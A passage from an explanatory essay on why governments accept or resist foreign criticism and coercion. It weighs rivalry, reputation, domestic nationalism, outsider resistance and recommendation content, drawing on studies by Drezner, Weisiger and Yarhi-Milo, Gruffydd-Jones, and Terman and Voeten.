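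Because 39 cases are few for ordinary statistics, Drezner also looked for combinations of conditions that were present whenever a republic made a significant concession and absent whenever it didn't. The only one he found was that the republic did not expect conflict with Russia and Russia made no military threat. Drezner acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to errors in classifying cases. It also doesn't show whether Russia's friends were less afraid of conceding or objected less to the concession itself. Belarus's government may have had few objections to joining a treaty with Russia that Estonia's would have hated. The voting data from the Universal Periodic Review have the same problem.

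Drezner's comparison of the two Koreas partly addresses this by holding the issue constant. The United States wanted both countries to give up nuclear weapons programmes, and he judges that refusal would have cost them about the same. South Korea gave in to threatened sanctions in the mid-1970s. North Korea held out in the early 1990s until the United States offered fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors. But South Korea had an American defence commitment, so a bomb was presumably worth less to it.

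### Does backing down earn a reputation for weakness?

Many leaders have believed that giving in to a rival looks weak. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by arguing that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. In 1975, shortly after the American defeat in Vietnam, the Ford administration reacted aggressively to Cambodia's seizure of an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, to show that the United States was still resolute.

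Some political scientists think these leaders were mistaken. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) sets out their case before arguing against it. Jonathan Mercer, drawing on psychology, argues that leaders attribute a rival's firmness, which is unwelcome, to its character, but attribute its backing down to circumstances and so don't expect it to back down next time. Rivals can therefore earn a reputation for resolve but not for weakness.

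Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and American–Soviet relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted what an opponent would do based on whether it had backed down before. They looked at the opponent's power and at what it had at stake. If Press and Mercer are right, *F* is close to zero, and a government that refuses a rival in order to look strong is wasting its effort.

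Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have two objections. First, a state's past conduct is evidence about its interests, so a leader who says "they don't care enough about this to fight" may have reached that view by watching earlier retreats, without mentioning them. Second, the doubters studied crises, when leaders are busy with new information. Reputation should matter more beforehand, when a government decides whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force over a colonial question. A historian who looked only at the weeks after the invasion would find no sign of this reasoning.

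They then tested the claim on a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats to use force up to actual fighting. A state acquired a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They assumed this reputation would fade, so its score starts at 1 in the following year and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero.

A state that had yielded in the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to be the target of a new dispute as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Some states get into many disputes, and accounting for this reduced the figure to a little over two. The result held in a different database of crises, and when the researchers compared each pair of states only with itself at different times. That comparison addresses the objection that weak states both yield more and are challenged more often, but it doesn't fully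 rule out that a state's recent decline led it both to yield and to face new challenges.

Although the relative increase is large, the absolute increase may be small. There were fewer than 13 of these disputes a year, on average, among all pairs of states in the world. Doubling such a low risk shouldn't worry a government much unless the other state already picks fights with it, as a rival does.

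The researchers also found limits to how far a reputation travels:

- Yielding in a territorial dispute made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, one that fell just short of statistical significance.
- When they left out the state to which the target had yielded, the increase in the risk of a challenge was about 60 percent instead of over 100 percent. Bystanders draw conclusions, but weaker ones.
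- It made no detectable difference whether the leader who had backed down was still in office.

These results count against both the strong form of the doubters' position and the idea that a retreat anywhere invites challenges everywhere. A critic who replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about foreign policy, accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries. But the critic denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another, a point on which the two sides are not very far apart.

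A state's reputation may also depend on more than its past actions. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, reports a survey that asked people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries how China would behave in a crisis with their own country. Those who thought China stronger expected it to be more resolute, but so did those who disliked China, and dislike predicted this expectation about as well as perceived strength did. The respondents were ordinary citizens, but if officials think at all similarly, a single concession to a hostile state may damage a government's reputation for resolve less than the government fears.

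Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that allied states were generally *more* likely than others to have militarised disputes, after allowing for distance, power and type of government. They counted any formal security relationship as an alliance, so the category may include states that signed a pact because they distrusted each other. Still, the result suggests that alignment, which Drezner generally uses to measure whether two states expect conflict, is a rough measure.

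However, the leaders' beliefs are enough to explain how targets behave. A government that wrongly thinks a concession will invite more demands will refuse just as firmly as one that is right. Whether the belief is true matters for advising governments and for how easily a critic could talk them out of it.

### The price of backing down at home

A leader who gives way may also lose support at home, which adds to *C*. Chinese officials often say that popular nationalism limits how far they can compromise. Quek and Johnston (2017) tested this in *Can China Back Down?*, using a 2015 survey experiment in China. They presented a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan and compared several ways a Chinese leader might make concessions more acceptable.

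Four of these ways of backing down raised approval of the leader: promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, pointing to the harm conflict would do to China's development, and accepting United Nations mediation. Quek and Johnston found that approval fell below the baseline only when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and that it fell most among nationalists and hawks. They conclude that if public opinion does constrain China's leaders, American threats meant to force a retreat could make retreating harder.

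The opponent was Japan throughout, one of China's most obvious rivals, and the public punished a concession only when it looked forced. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the weakness argument, in which the critic's identity alone makes giving in humiliating. But in the condition where the public punished the concession, the threat came from the United States, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to the threat and how much to the country making it. To separate the two, a researcher would need a version in which the United States criticised China without threatening it, or one in which a friendlier state made the threat.

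The respondents were also judging an imaginary leader, and it is uncertain how much disapproval a real Chinese leader would tolerate. *Harnessing the Masses*, a doctoral dissertation on Chinese public opinion and international conflict, gives some reason to think that public opinion constrains leaders less than the responses suggest. It argues that Chinese citizens weigh up conflicts in a fairly calculating way. Support for hawkish policies can dwindle, which gives leaders a reason to back down.

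Governments also have a motive to exaggerate domestic pressure, because foreigners will ask for less if they believe a leader can't concede. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes Chinese public opinion as a diplomatic weapon that Beijing has used in several regional crises, even though the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling it. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, examines one of these crises, the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal. A wave of nationalist anger online drew attention to China's threats, and Chubb argues that it helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized the reef. When a target says its public won't let it concede, that may be true or it may be a negotiating position, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

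### From threats to criticism

Nearly all of this evidence concerns threats of military force or economic punishment. Criticism often comes with neither, which changes the choice between compliance and defiance in several ways.

*E* is usually small. For the rival in the earlier example it was about 0.5, while the target would lose 5 by making the change, so it would refuse even if it expected no later demands. The fear of looking weak can change the decision only when the target would lose little by complying. Suppose it would lose 0.3. It would comply if the matter ended there, but with a 0.5 chance of another demand each time it complies, the expected total loss is 0.6 and it refuses. So for plain criticism, the theory mainly explains why governments turn down small and reasonable requests from rivals.

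The Universal Periodic Review offers little support for the view that giving in to a rival looks weak, since a government's closeness to the critic affected acceptance slightly more when the recommendation was demanding. But this is weak evidence against the view, because governments accept nearly all of the mildest recommendations anyway.

Giving in to criticism also probably does not affect a state's reputation for resolve, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define as willingness to risk war. A government that releases a prisoner after foreign complaints reveals very little about whether it would fight over an island. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that a reputation earned on one issue carries over poorly to others, which suggests that conceding on human rights would mostly invite more complaints about human rights. That could harm an authoritarian government, since the next complaint might concern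 elections, but much less than appearing unwilling to defend its territory would.

Resisting criticism may also bring less benefit than resisting a military threat. A record of resistance deters military challenges because a challenger risks a war, but a state that merely criticises runs no such risk. If it only wants to stigmatise the target, it will criticise again whether or not the target complies, so the later criticism doesn't belong in *F*. The fear of further demands makes more sense against a rival that wants the change, because success would encourage it to ask again. Sincerity, which makes an ally's criticism more effective in Terman's theory, could therefore make a rival's criticism more dangerous to accept.

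The political damage at home probably carries over best from threats to criticism, because opponents can accuse a government of kowtowing whether or not the foreign critic threatened anything. However, Quek and Johnston's experiment found a penalty for yielding to military threats, and we can't safely assume a similar one for yielding to a critical speech. Without a threat, the government can also more easily present the change as its own decision.

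### How a target can concede more cheaply

Keeping the pressure private is the most obvious way to help a government give in without looking weak. Drezner noticed that coercion between rivals was much more public than coercion between allies. The United States did not announce its pressure over South Korea's nuclear programme until afterwards, and the South Korean government declined to comment. Pressure on North Korea was debated openly in Washington and at the Security Council, and North Korea issued a stream of press releases denouncing the United States. Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television. Russia said much less about its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian republics, and that pressure was far more effective.

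Drezner reads the publicity as a by-product of rivalry. But his finding could also mean that quiet pressure works better and that allies happen to use it more. If so, some of the advantage he attributes to low expectations of conflict comes from privacy, and an ally would lose part of that advantage by issuing a public rebuke.

Keeping a concession private can't fully protect the target from looking weak, because the rival still knows that it gave way. Judging by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures, a state's opponent in a dispute draws a stronger conclusion from a retreat than bystanders do. Secrecy does hide the retreat from third parties and voters. A critic can complain in public and negotiate in private, and the target can change its practice without saying why, although outsiders will then find it hard to tell whether anything has changed.

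Giving in to a rival is easier when the rival also gives something up. The target gains something to set against what it gives up, and neither side learns that pressure alone is enough. In the 2015 US–China accord on commercial cyber theft, for example, both governments made the same commitment. Some evidence suggests that the Chinese public would accept such trades even on territory. China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026) reports a survey in which a plurality supported negotiating over China's claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States. The proposal was hypothetical, and respondents might not support an actual deal.

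*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999) explains why exchanges between rivals are hard to arrange. A state hesitates to offer a rival a benefit because doing so may weaken its own position in the next dispute. Each side must also be able to see whether the other has kept its word, and unless both act at the same time, the side that receives its share first is tempted not to deliver its own. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea received fuel oil years before it had to admit full nuclear inspections, and by late 1998 there were signs that it would back out. The Clinton administration tried and failed to use trade to get China to change its human rights practices. Mutual restraint avoids some of these problems if each side can observe it and can abandon it when the other cheats.

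A government can also justify the change on grounds unrelated to the rival. In the Chinese experiment, the justifications cited peace, development or the United Nations. The Universal Periodic Review would seem to let every government do the same, since a state can say that it is answering the UN rather than the country that made the recommendation. Even so, governments accept fewer recommendations from states that are politically distant from them. Either this justification doesn't protect them enough from looking weak, or they refuse for some other reason.

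States sometimes hide a concession behind defiant rhetoric. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) examines three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere and argues that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, while keeping up harsh rhetoric. A researcher who coded only the official statements from such a crisis would record a refusal even though China had backed down.

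## The view that people resist criticism from any outsider

Terman and Drezner both explain a target government's response by what it expects from the critic, whether a partnership worth keeping or further demands. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, focuses instead on the people who hear the criticism. They may take foreign condemnation of one of their group's practices as an insult to the group, and so to themselves, and reward a leader who hits back. On this view, criticism from a friendly country can cause the same anger as criticism from a rival, because both are outsiders.

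### How criticism comes to sound like contempt

Snyder accepts that shame is a powerful motive. But he argues that when cultural outsiders seem to condemn local customs, people easily hear contempt and start to worry about their group's autonomy and security. Religious and political elites then use traditional norms to recruit ordinary people into resisting. If the resistance grows into mass movements and lasting institutions, the critics may end up further from their goal than when they started.

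The last step in Snyder's argument makes him more pessimistic than Terman. In Terman's theory, a bad relationship can improve, and the critic's words would then carry more weight. But a movement built to defend a practice against foreigners will probably outlast the quarrel that produced it.

Leaders can benefit from this kind of resistance. Uhuru Kenyatta won Kenya's presidency while under indictment by the International Criminal Court, after campaigning against the court's "imperialism". Kenya had joined the court voluntarily, and the court was not a geopolitical rival.

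Snyder's view also better explains the case of Uganda, where people rallied behind the bill against homosexuality even though the governments condemning it were donors. The donors were still foreigners judging Ugandan morals. But Terman says in a CISAC interview, *State shaming often ineffective*, that shaming over gay rights will fail in a country that doesn't accept the norm, and she names Uganda as a possible example. Because the donors were outsiders and also appealed to a norm that many Ugandans rejected, the case can't show which mattered more.

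Snyder counts only emotional denunciation as shaming, so his claim is narrower than the idea that people resist criticism from any outsider. On his account, a foreign government that recommends better record-keeping in prisons shouldn't provoke anyone. The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to test by varying only the critic, because the topic and tone should matter too.

### The intergroup sensitivity effect

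The broader idea that people are more sensitive to criticism from outsiders, whatever its content, comes from social psychology. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reports three experiments on how members of a group respond to criticism of it. In experiments of this kind, everyone reads the same critical remarks, and the researchers vary only whether the speaker belongs to the group. People are more receptive when the speaker is a fellow member, a pattern psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect.

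Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three further experiments to test whether people resist outsiders' criticism because of attachment to their group or because of how they judge the critic. Outsiders' lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the resistance, though it would be a sensible reason to discount a critic who had never seen the country. In the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), Hornsey said that Australians were just as defensive toward foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as toward those who had never been there. He attributed some of the defensiveness to suspicion about the outsider's motives.

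If suspicion is the cause, Snyder's and Terman's views are closer together. People may trust an insider's criticism because they assume the insider wants the group to do well. *Intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions* (Liang et al., 2021) gives this assumption some support, citing research in which strongly attached members criticised their group because they thought its norms were harming it. An ally could in principle gain similar trust, but the Australian result suggests that this would be difficult, since foreigners who had lived in the country for years had gained none.

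The evidence for the effect is broad but not especially rigorous. Hornsey's team found it among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students, and *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports it among African American, European American and Latino students. But Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, judge that the classic studies were largely underpowered, with too few participants to measure the effect reliably. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. The early researchers also relied on what people said about a critic when their answers had no consequences.

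Sensitivity also differs from backlash, in which criticism pushes support below its starting level. Suppose 50 percent of a public supports a reform before anyone criticises the government, and support rises to 60 percent after an insider's criticism but only to 54 percent after an outsider's. These invented figures would show a clear sensitivity effect, even though the outsider's criticism helped. To detect backlash, researchers need a group of people who heard no criticism.

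According to *Who says we are bad people?* (2010), people may be surprisingly responsive to an outsider's criticism when doing nothing might lead others to think badly of them. Concern for the group's image explained the pattern. The same concern also makes people defensive, so attachment to a group can lead them either to deny a fault or to correct it. Their choice probably depends on how much they would have to give up to correct it and whether anyone else is watching.

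### Reactive devaluation

A related effect is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In 2002 the Israeli psychologist Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israel's government had written. Participants who thought the plan was Palestinian rated it less favourably than those who thought it was Israeli.

The plan was the same in both versions, so the difference in responses cannot be explained by opponents proposing worse plans. A critic can therefore damage a reform by recommending it. A government's domestic opponents may argue for a change for years, and a foreign demand for the same change can then make it look like the foreigners' idea.

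The experiment is weaker evidence about outsiders in general. The Palestinians were the other party to the conflict, so Terman would also expect this result. To show that people devalue a proposal because it comes from any outsider, a researcher would also need to attribute the plan to a friendly foreign country.

### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict that a rival's criticism will go down badly. They differ over other foreigners, as the table shows.

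| Who criticises | If people resist outsiders | If people resist rivals |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow citizen | The best reception | No clear prediction |
| An ally | Resistance | A hearing, and perhaps a change |
| A foreign body with no special tie | Resistance | Little effect either way |
| A rival | Resistance | Resistance, and often backlash |

An experiment that compares one foreign critic with no critic can't show whether people resist criticism from any outsider or from rivals in particular. Testing this requires at least two critics, one of them foreign but not a rival. Researchers have run such experiments in China and Israel, and the results support different views.

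### A rival and a neutral critic in China

Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read no criticism. A second read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and urged the government to improve them. A third read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman. Gruffydd-Jones chose women's rights because researchers in China cannot ask about more sensitive rights without putting people at risk. Over half of the people who read no criticism saw women's rights in China as a problem.

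The American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights in China were not good enough, and reduced their willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism had no clear effect. A clear result for one critic and an unclear one for the other wouldn't prove that they differed, but the difference between them on the first question was also statistically significant.

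The African Union is as foreign to China as the United States is, yet its criticism caused no backlash, which counts against the idea that people resist criticism from any outsider. On average, though, it didn't persuade people either. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places. Many thought the African Union's concern was genuine, but they often dismissed it because Africa has its own problems with gender equality. Terman could reply that the African Union had nothing the Chinese public was afraid to lose.

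Perceived American hostility seems to explain the reaction to US criticism better than dislike of the United States does. People with a favourable view of the country were, if anything, more affected by its criticism. The reaction was stronger among those who distrusted the American government's policy towards China and among those who had more national pride. Many interviewees said that the United States would make such comments only to "attack" China.

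It is less obvious why people would move away from the critic's position instead of just ignoring it. Gruffydd-Jones argues that people who feel their nation is under attack think up reasons why the critic is wrong and come to believe them. He accepts that such reversals are rare and that people usually adjust their opinions sensibly when they learn something new. In the interviews, many people did offer reasons, such as the progress Chinese women had made over time. This is some evidence that they weren't merely annoyed, although only a long-term study could show whether their new opinions lasted.

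At the end of the survey, Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. When he asked the question about women's rights again, the backlash against the American criticism had disappeared. If the added sentence caused this, a rival could avoid much of the backlash by being careful about whom it blames. However, everyone who had read the criticism also read the extra sentence, so their irritation might have worn off by the second time they answered even without it.

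### A fellow citizen and an ally's citizen in Israel

In *Whose critique matters?*, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin compared insiders with foreigners in a survey of Jewish Israelis. Some respondents read a statement that Israel bore responsibility for the dismal condition of the Palestinians and must act to change it. The speaker was an Israeli, a Jewish American or an American, and spoke either to Israelis or to an international audience. Other respondents read no criticism. UC Merced's *Study Examined How Jewish Israelis React to Human Rights Criticism* (2024) reports that the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people in the autumn of 2021.

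Respondents agreed more with the Israeli critic and thought better of them. Compared with people who read no criticism, those who read it from an American or a Jewish American became less supportive of improving Israel's treatment of the Palestinians, while those who read it from an Israeli did not. Shared religion or ancestry helped the Jewish American critic only slightly, by making respondents think better of their intentions. But respondents thought even an Israeli's criticism was less constructive when the audience was international.

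The result counts against Terman's claim that people find friends' criticism more credible. The United States is Israel's most important ally and supplies it with weapons and diplomatic support, so if friendship made criticism persuasive, an American critic should have done better than this. But the critic was a private person, and nobody would expect a private American's disappointment to end American weapons supplies to Israel. The experiment therefore doesn't test the part of Terman's theory that depends on having a relationship to lose.

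*Whose critique matters?* did not include a critic from a hostile country. An Iranian making the same statement might have caused a much larger backlash, in which case both foreignness and rivalry would matter. The paper also describes the direct effect on opinion as limited, so the backlash was probably not dramatic.

*Shaming During War* (UCLA Nazarian Center, 2025) describes two later experiments that Abramson and Menon ran during the war between Israel and Hamas. One compared Jewish American petitions addressed to the Israeli government with petitions addressed to the Biden administration. The other compared criticism from two American Jewish organisations, the centre-right AIPAC and the centre-left J Street. Criticism neither increased support for changing how Israel fought the war nor caused a backlash. However, J Street's criticism did increase support for condemning settler violence,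 which was perhaps the least demanding option.

Snyder's argument implies that there should be more backlash in wartime, when people are most afraid for their group. Perhaps opinion had hardened so much that a petition couldn't move it in either direction. But these critics were all from the diaspora, so the experiments are weak evidence of how Israelis would have reacted to criticism from a foreign government.

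The results from China and Israel may be consistent if people judge how hostile criticism is by its subject as well as its source. Gruffydd-Jones (2022), in *Hostile Forces*, expects criticism to seem more hostile when it comes from a geopolitical opponent at a tense time, when it touches the integrity of the nation, or when it is vague and contains nothing new. Israel's treatment of the Palestinians is part of a conflict over territory and survival, so any foreigner who raises it may sound like an enemy. Women's rights in China are a less sensitive subject, and there only criticism from the rival seemed hostile. This explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results, and nobody has yet tested the same critics on the same public with both kinds of subject.

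Publics don't always resist foreign criticism, either. Gruffydd-Jones cites research across many countries showing that, in the year after foreign shaming, people became less likely to believe that their government respected human rights. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz found that Americans became more supportive of keeping to the Paris Agreement when foreign countries shamed the United States.

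### People who would not have read the criticism

In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) lists Terman's 2023 book, which includes her own survey experiments, among the research that has found a backlash. He observes that backlash generally occurs where governments have presented foreign pressure as an attack on the nation. He also sees a problem with all these experiments, including Terman's and his own earlier one, because the researchers showed people foreign criticism whether or not they would otherwise have read it.

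His own experiment, in June 2021, had 1,163 Chinese participants. He first asked them which of three articles they would like to read: one about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, one about foreign students in Guangzhou getting vaccinated, or one about monster movies. He then randomly gave each of them either the article about American criticism or the one about monster movies, regardless of their choice. In the criticism, the US Secretary of State accused China of concealing the outbreak and said it should be held responsible for the epidemic.

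Only 397 people, about a third, chose the criticism. Of these, 62 percent had above-average nationalism scores, compared with 74 percent of the others. Gruffydd-Jones had predicted that nationalists would be more likely to choose it, on the theory that they enjoy getting angry at foreigners.

Reading the criticism had almost no effect on the people who had chosen it. Among those who hadn't, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8. It also made them 3.2 points more likely to believe that China was the best country in the world and 5.2 points more likely to believe that it was democratic. The difference between the two groups in overall support for the government and country was statistically significant. But only a third of the sample chose the criticism, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on them. It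 also probably understates the backlash, because everyone had seen the critical headline, including those who then read about monster movies.

The size of a backlash therefore depends on how many reluctant readers see the criticism. If only willing readers see it, satisfaction with the central government hardly changes. If everyone sees it, satisfaction rises by about 2 points, because it rises by 3 points among two thirds of the public and doesn't change among the rest. Editors and social media users largely determine who sees the criticism in most countries, but in China the government has a great deal of control over this.

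*Citizens and Condemnation* illustrates how the Chinese government uses that control. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011, and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had reported 228 of them. After accounting for how prominent each case was abroad, pressure from the United States was more than twice as likely to be reported as pressure from other Western sources, and about eleven times as likely as pressure from non-Western ones. His English-language sources may omit some non-Western criticism, but the omitted cases were presumably even more obscure.

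In the four weeks after a geopolitical incident between China and the United States, the newspaper carried about five times as much American criticism as in other periods. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it even reported a congressional resolution on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, a subject Chinese media otherwise rarely mention. The editors also preferred general accusations, and reported 0.4 percent of the criticisms that gave specific information about violations, such as the names of people tortured.

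Chinese state media's handling of foreign criticism is evidence against the view that people resist criticism from any outsider. If they did, propaganda officials would have had reason to publish all of it. But when Turkish ministers described the Chinese crackdown after the 2009 violence in Urumqi as "genocide", state media did not report it. Officials may have thought that criticism from a Muslim country would sound too sincere, or they may have wanted to protect relations with Turkey. In either case, the critic's identity affected what they published.

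Chinese state media could present a country as a hostile critic. During the unrest in Tibet in 2008, Polish leaders were the first to threaten to boycott the Beijing Olympics, and Angela Merkel joined them. State media ignored both and attacked Nicolas Sarkozy, who had said only that he might not attend. Protesters in Paris had recently attacked the Olympic torch relay, so France was easy to present as an enemy, and Chinese people organised a boycott of French goods. Measures of alliances or UN votes would not have captured this difference between France and the other two countries.

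### From opinion to government decisions

Surveys measure public opinion, which a government need not follow. But public opinion does sometimes change policy in China, even on punishment. Gruffydd-Jones describes how public anger over wrongful executions drove reforms to the death penalty, after which convictions fell by 75 percent between 2002 and 2013. In one of the best-known cases, another man confessed to the crime ten years after Nie Shubin was executed for it, and the authorities eventually exonerated Nie. Public opinion can also lead to harsher punishment. In 2011 a court retried the murderer Li Changkui and sentenced him to death after social media users complained that his life sentence was too lenient.

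These were large public outcries about domestic cases. A shift of three to seven points on a survey question, measured minutes after respondents read a paragraph, is a much weaker force. It is unlikely to decide anything by itself, though it might matter if the public were evenly divided or the government already wanted an excuse.

Foreign criticism can also move public opinion in two directions at once. The participants who hadn't chosen to read the American criticism of China's COVID-19 response became more supportive of their government, but their opinion of how it had handled the outbreak hardly changed. They also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the official response, including one by the United Nations. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that they may have wanted an inquiry to prove the critics wrong, or that the article had made them more worried about the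 virus. A government could conclude from these results that either refusing or allowing an inquiry would be popular. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction with the government would have found a backlash and missed the increased support for inquiries.

Governments can also yield to foreign criticism while the public resists it. In March 2015 the Chinese authorities arrested a group of feminist activists, and governments and organisations around the world condemned the arrests. The authorities released the activists on bail after about a month, and Gruffydd-Jones thinks concern about international reactions may well have contributed. Less than a year later, his survey found that American criticism made ordinary people less concerned about women's rights. Many activists had wanted the United States to speak up anyway. They may have been right if their most urgent need was to get people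 out of detention, even if they lost some public sympathy.

Under the earlier rule, a target compares the loss from ignoring a critic with the cost of giving in. Opinion experiments are evidence about only one part of that cost, the support a leader would lose by complying. They are better evidence for a country such as Israel, where the government can't stop voters from hearing what Americans say, than for China. A Chinese leader who wants to concede can censor the criticism and make the change quietly. One who wants to refuse can publicize it, and the nationalist anger that follows may then be as much a result of the decision to refuse as a reason for it.

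## The view that content, credibility and leverage matter more than friendship

Friendly and hostile governments rarely make the same requests of a target, and they rarely have the same means of punishing a refusal. A sceptic can therefore accept that governments agree to more of their friends' recommendations and still doubt that friendship is the reason. Friends may make easier requests, or governments may accept friends' recommendations out of politeness and then not act on them. Governments may also care less about who is criticising them than about whether the criticism is fair and what will happen if they ignore it.

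### Allies may ask for easier things

Some of the best evidence for this doubt comes from Terman herself. In 2022 she and Joshua Byun published *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, which found that states raise sensitive subjects with their adversaries and safer ones with their friends. Sensitive subjects are roughly those on which giving way could weaken a government's hold on power. A government can open shelters for victims of domestic violence without weakening its hold, but freeing its opponents and letting them run for office might weaken it.

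Friends' higher acceptance rate could then come from the subjects they choose. Terman and Voeten control for issue and severity, which deals with part of this problem. The issue alone made a large difference. Across all recommendations, governments were 10 percentage points more likely to accept those about women, children or trafficking than those in the comparison group, 8 points more likely to accept those about economic and social rights, and 4 points less likely to accept those about physical integrity, a category that includes the death penalty.

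But the eight issue groups, which an algorithm merged from 54 narrower ones, are as coarse as the severity levels. A recommendation to protect journalists from assault and one to release an opposition leader could both be classed as severe recommendations about speech and political participation, and a friend might make the first and a rival the second.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Within one category of severe recommendations, suppose that governments accept 75 percent of the easier requests and 35 percent of the harder ones, no matter who asks. If 60 percent of a friend's requests are easy, and only 40 percent of a more distant state's, the acceptance rates are

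friend: (0.6 × 75) + (0.4 × 35) = 59 percent

distant state: (0.4 × 75) + (0.6 × 35) = 51 percent

Friendship contributed nothing to the 8-point gap in this example, yet the gap is the same size as the one Terman and Voeten found among the most demanding recommendations when the critic was one standard deviation closer to the target.

This could happen only if easy and hard requests *within* a category differed by 40 points, whereas the most and least acceptable categories in the real data differ by about 30. Friends would also have to pick the easy requests much more often, although closer critics were only slightly milder overall. Hidden differences in content therefore probably explain some but not all of the friends' advantage, and we can't determine how much from the UPR estimates. The advantage is larger among demanding recommendations, but both accounts predict this, because a friend's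 opinion should count most there and requests also have the most room to differ in difficulty.

The records are also subject to selection bias, because they contain answers only to recommendations that governments chose to make. A friend that expects a refusal may keep quiet or raise the matter privately. Its public recommendations are then the ones it thought would succeed, so it looks more persuasive than it is. The bias could also run the other way. If friends settle easy matters privately, as Drezner's observation about quiet pressure between allies suggests they might, they will go public only over the hard ones, and the records will understate their influence.

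Terman and Voeten's selection model doesn't correct for a friend's choice of subject, because it relies on membership of the Human Rights Council, which doesn't determine what a government speaks about. The model did show that whatever unmeasured factors made a government more likely to speak also made it somewhat milder.

Some of the exchanges may even be arranged. Terman and Voeten cite a diplomat who thought many states use the review to "protect" and "support" each other, and they note that friendly speakers often expect the same treatment when their own turn comes. They also mention leaked documents showing that the United Kingdom traded votes with Saudi Arabia so that both would win seats on the Human Rights Council. Governments that trade votes could presumably also agree beforehand on a recommendation that the target would gladly accept.

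Terman's theory predicts that friends will prefer safe subjects, since they have a relationship to protect. But this preference only shows that friends are tactful, and doesn't show that they are persuasive. Anyone hoping to recruit a friend of the target needs to know whether that friend would succeed with the demand a rival is now making, and friends' success with easier demands doesn't show that.

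### Accepting a recommendation is not acting on it

Terman and Voeten acknowledge that their findings can't establish how the Universal Periodic Review affects human rights in practice. They treat acceptance as a "meaningful, if not determinative, sign of compliance", partly because of *Beyond promises* (2014), a follow-up study by UPR Info, the organisation that collects the records. The study covered the first reviews of 165 countries, about two and a half years after each one. UPR Info asked governments, national human rights institutions, UN agencies and private organisations about 20,452 recommendations and received comments on 11,527.

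Of those 11,527, governments had fully carried out 18 percent and partly carried out 30 percent. They had not carried out 48 percent, and for the remaining 4 percent the comments were too thin to judge. Governments had at least partly carried out 55 percent of the recommendations they had accepted, against 19 percent of those they had only "noted", the UN's term for not accepting. (Terman and Voeten give the first of these figures as 48 percent, but that is the rate for all recommendations together. The correct figure is better for their argument.)

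A gap of 36 points looks like good evidence that accepting a recommendation commits a government to something. It might only show that governments accept what they were going to do anyway. Suppose each government already intends to do some of the things that others recommend. It carries out 70 percent of what it intended and 10 percent of the rest, and accepting a recommendation makes no difference to either. If it had already intended three quarters of what it accepted, and 15 percent of what it didn't, then it carries out

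accepted: (0.75 × 70) + (0.25 × 10) = 55 percent

not accepted: (0.15 × 70) + (0.85 × 10) = 19 percent

These are the two rates that UPR Info found, produced here by a process in which acceptance has no effect. The invented figures don't prove that acceptance is useless, but they show that the same gap could arise whether acceptance is a binding promise or just an accurate forecast.

In one of UPR Info's own success stories, Slovenia recommended in May 2011 that Sierra Leone ratify two conventions against child labour, and Sierra Leone ratified both the following month. Governments seldom start and finish a ratification in a month, so the process was very likely under way before Slovenia made its recommendation. *Beyond promises* describes such recommendations as having "triggered" action, but the data show only that action followed them.

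Differences in how easy recommendations are to carry out could produce the same gap. According to UPR Info, governments most often carried out recommendations about HIV/AIDS, human trafficking and disability, and least often those about freedom of movement, land rights and the death penalty. If governments also accept the easier recommendations more readily, which seems likely, then ease makes both acceptance and implementation more likely without one causing the other.

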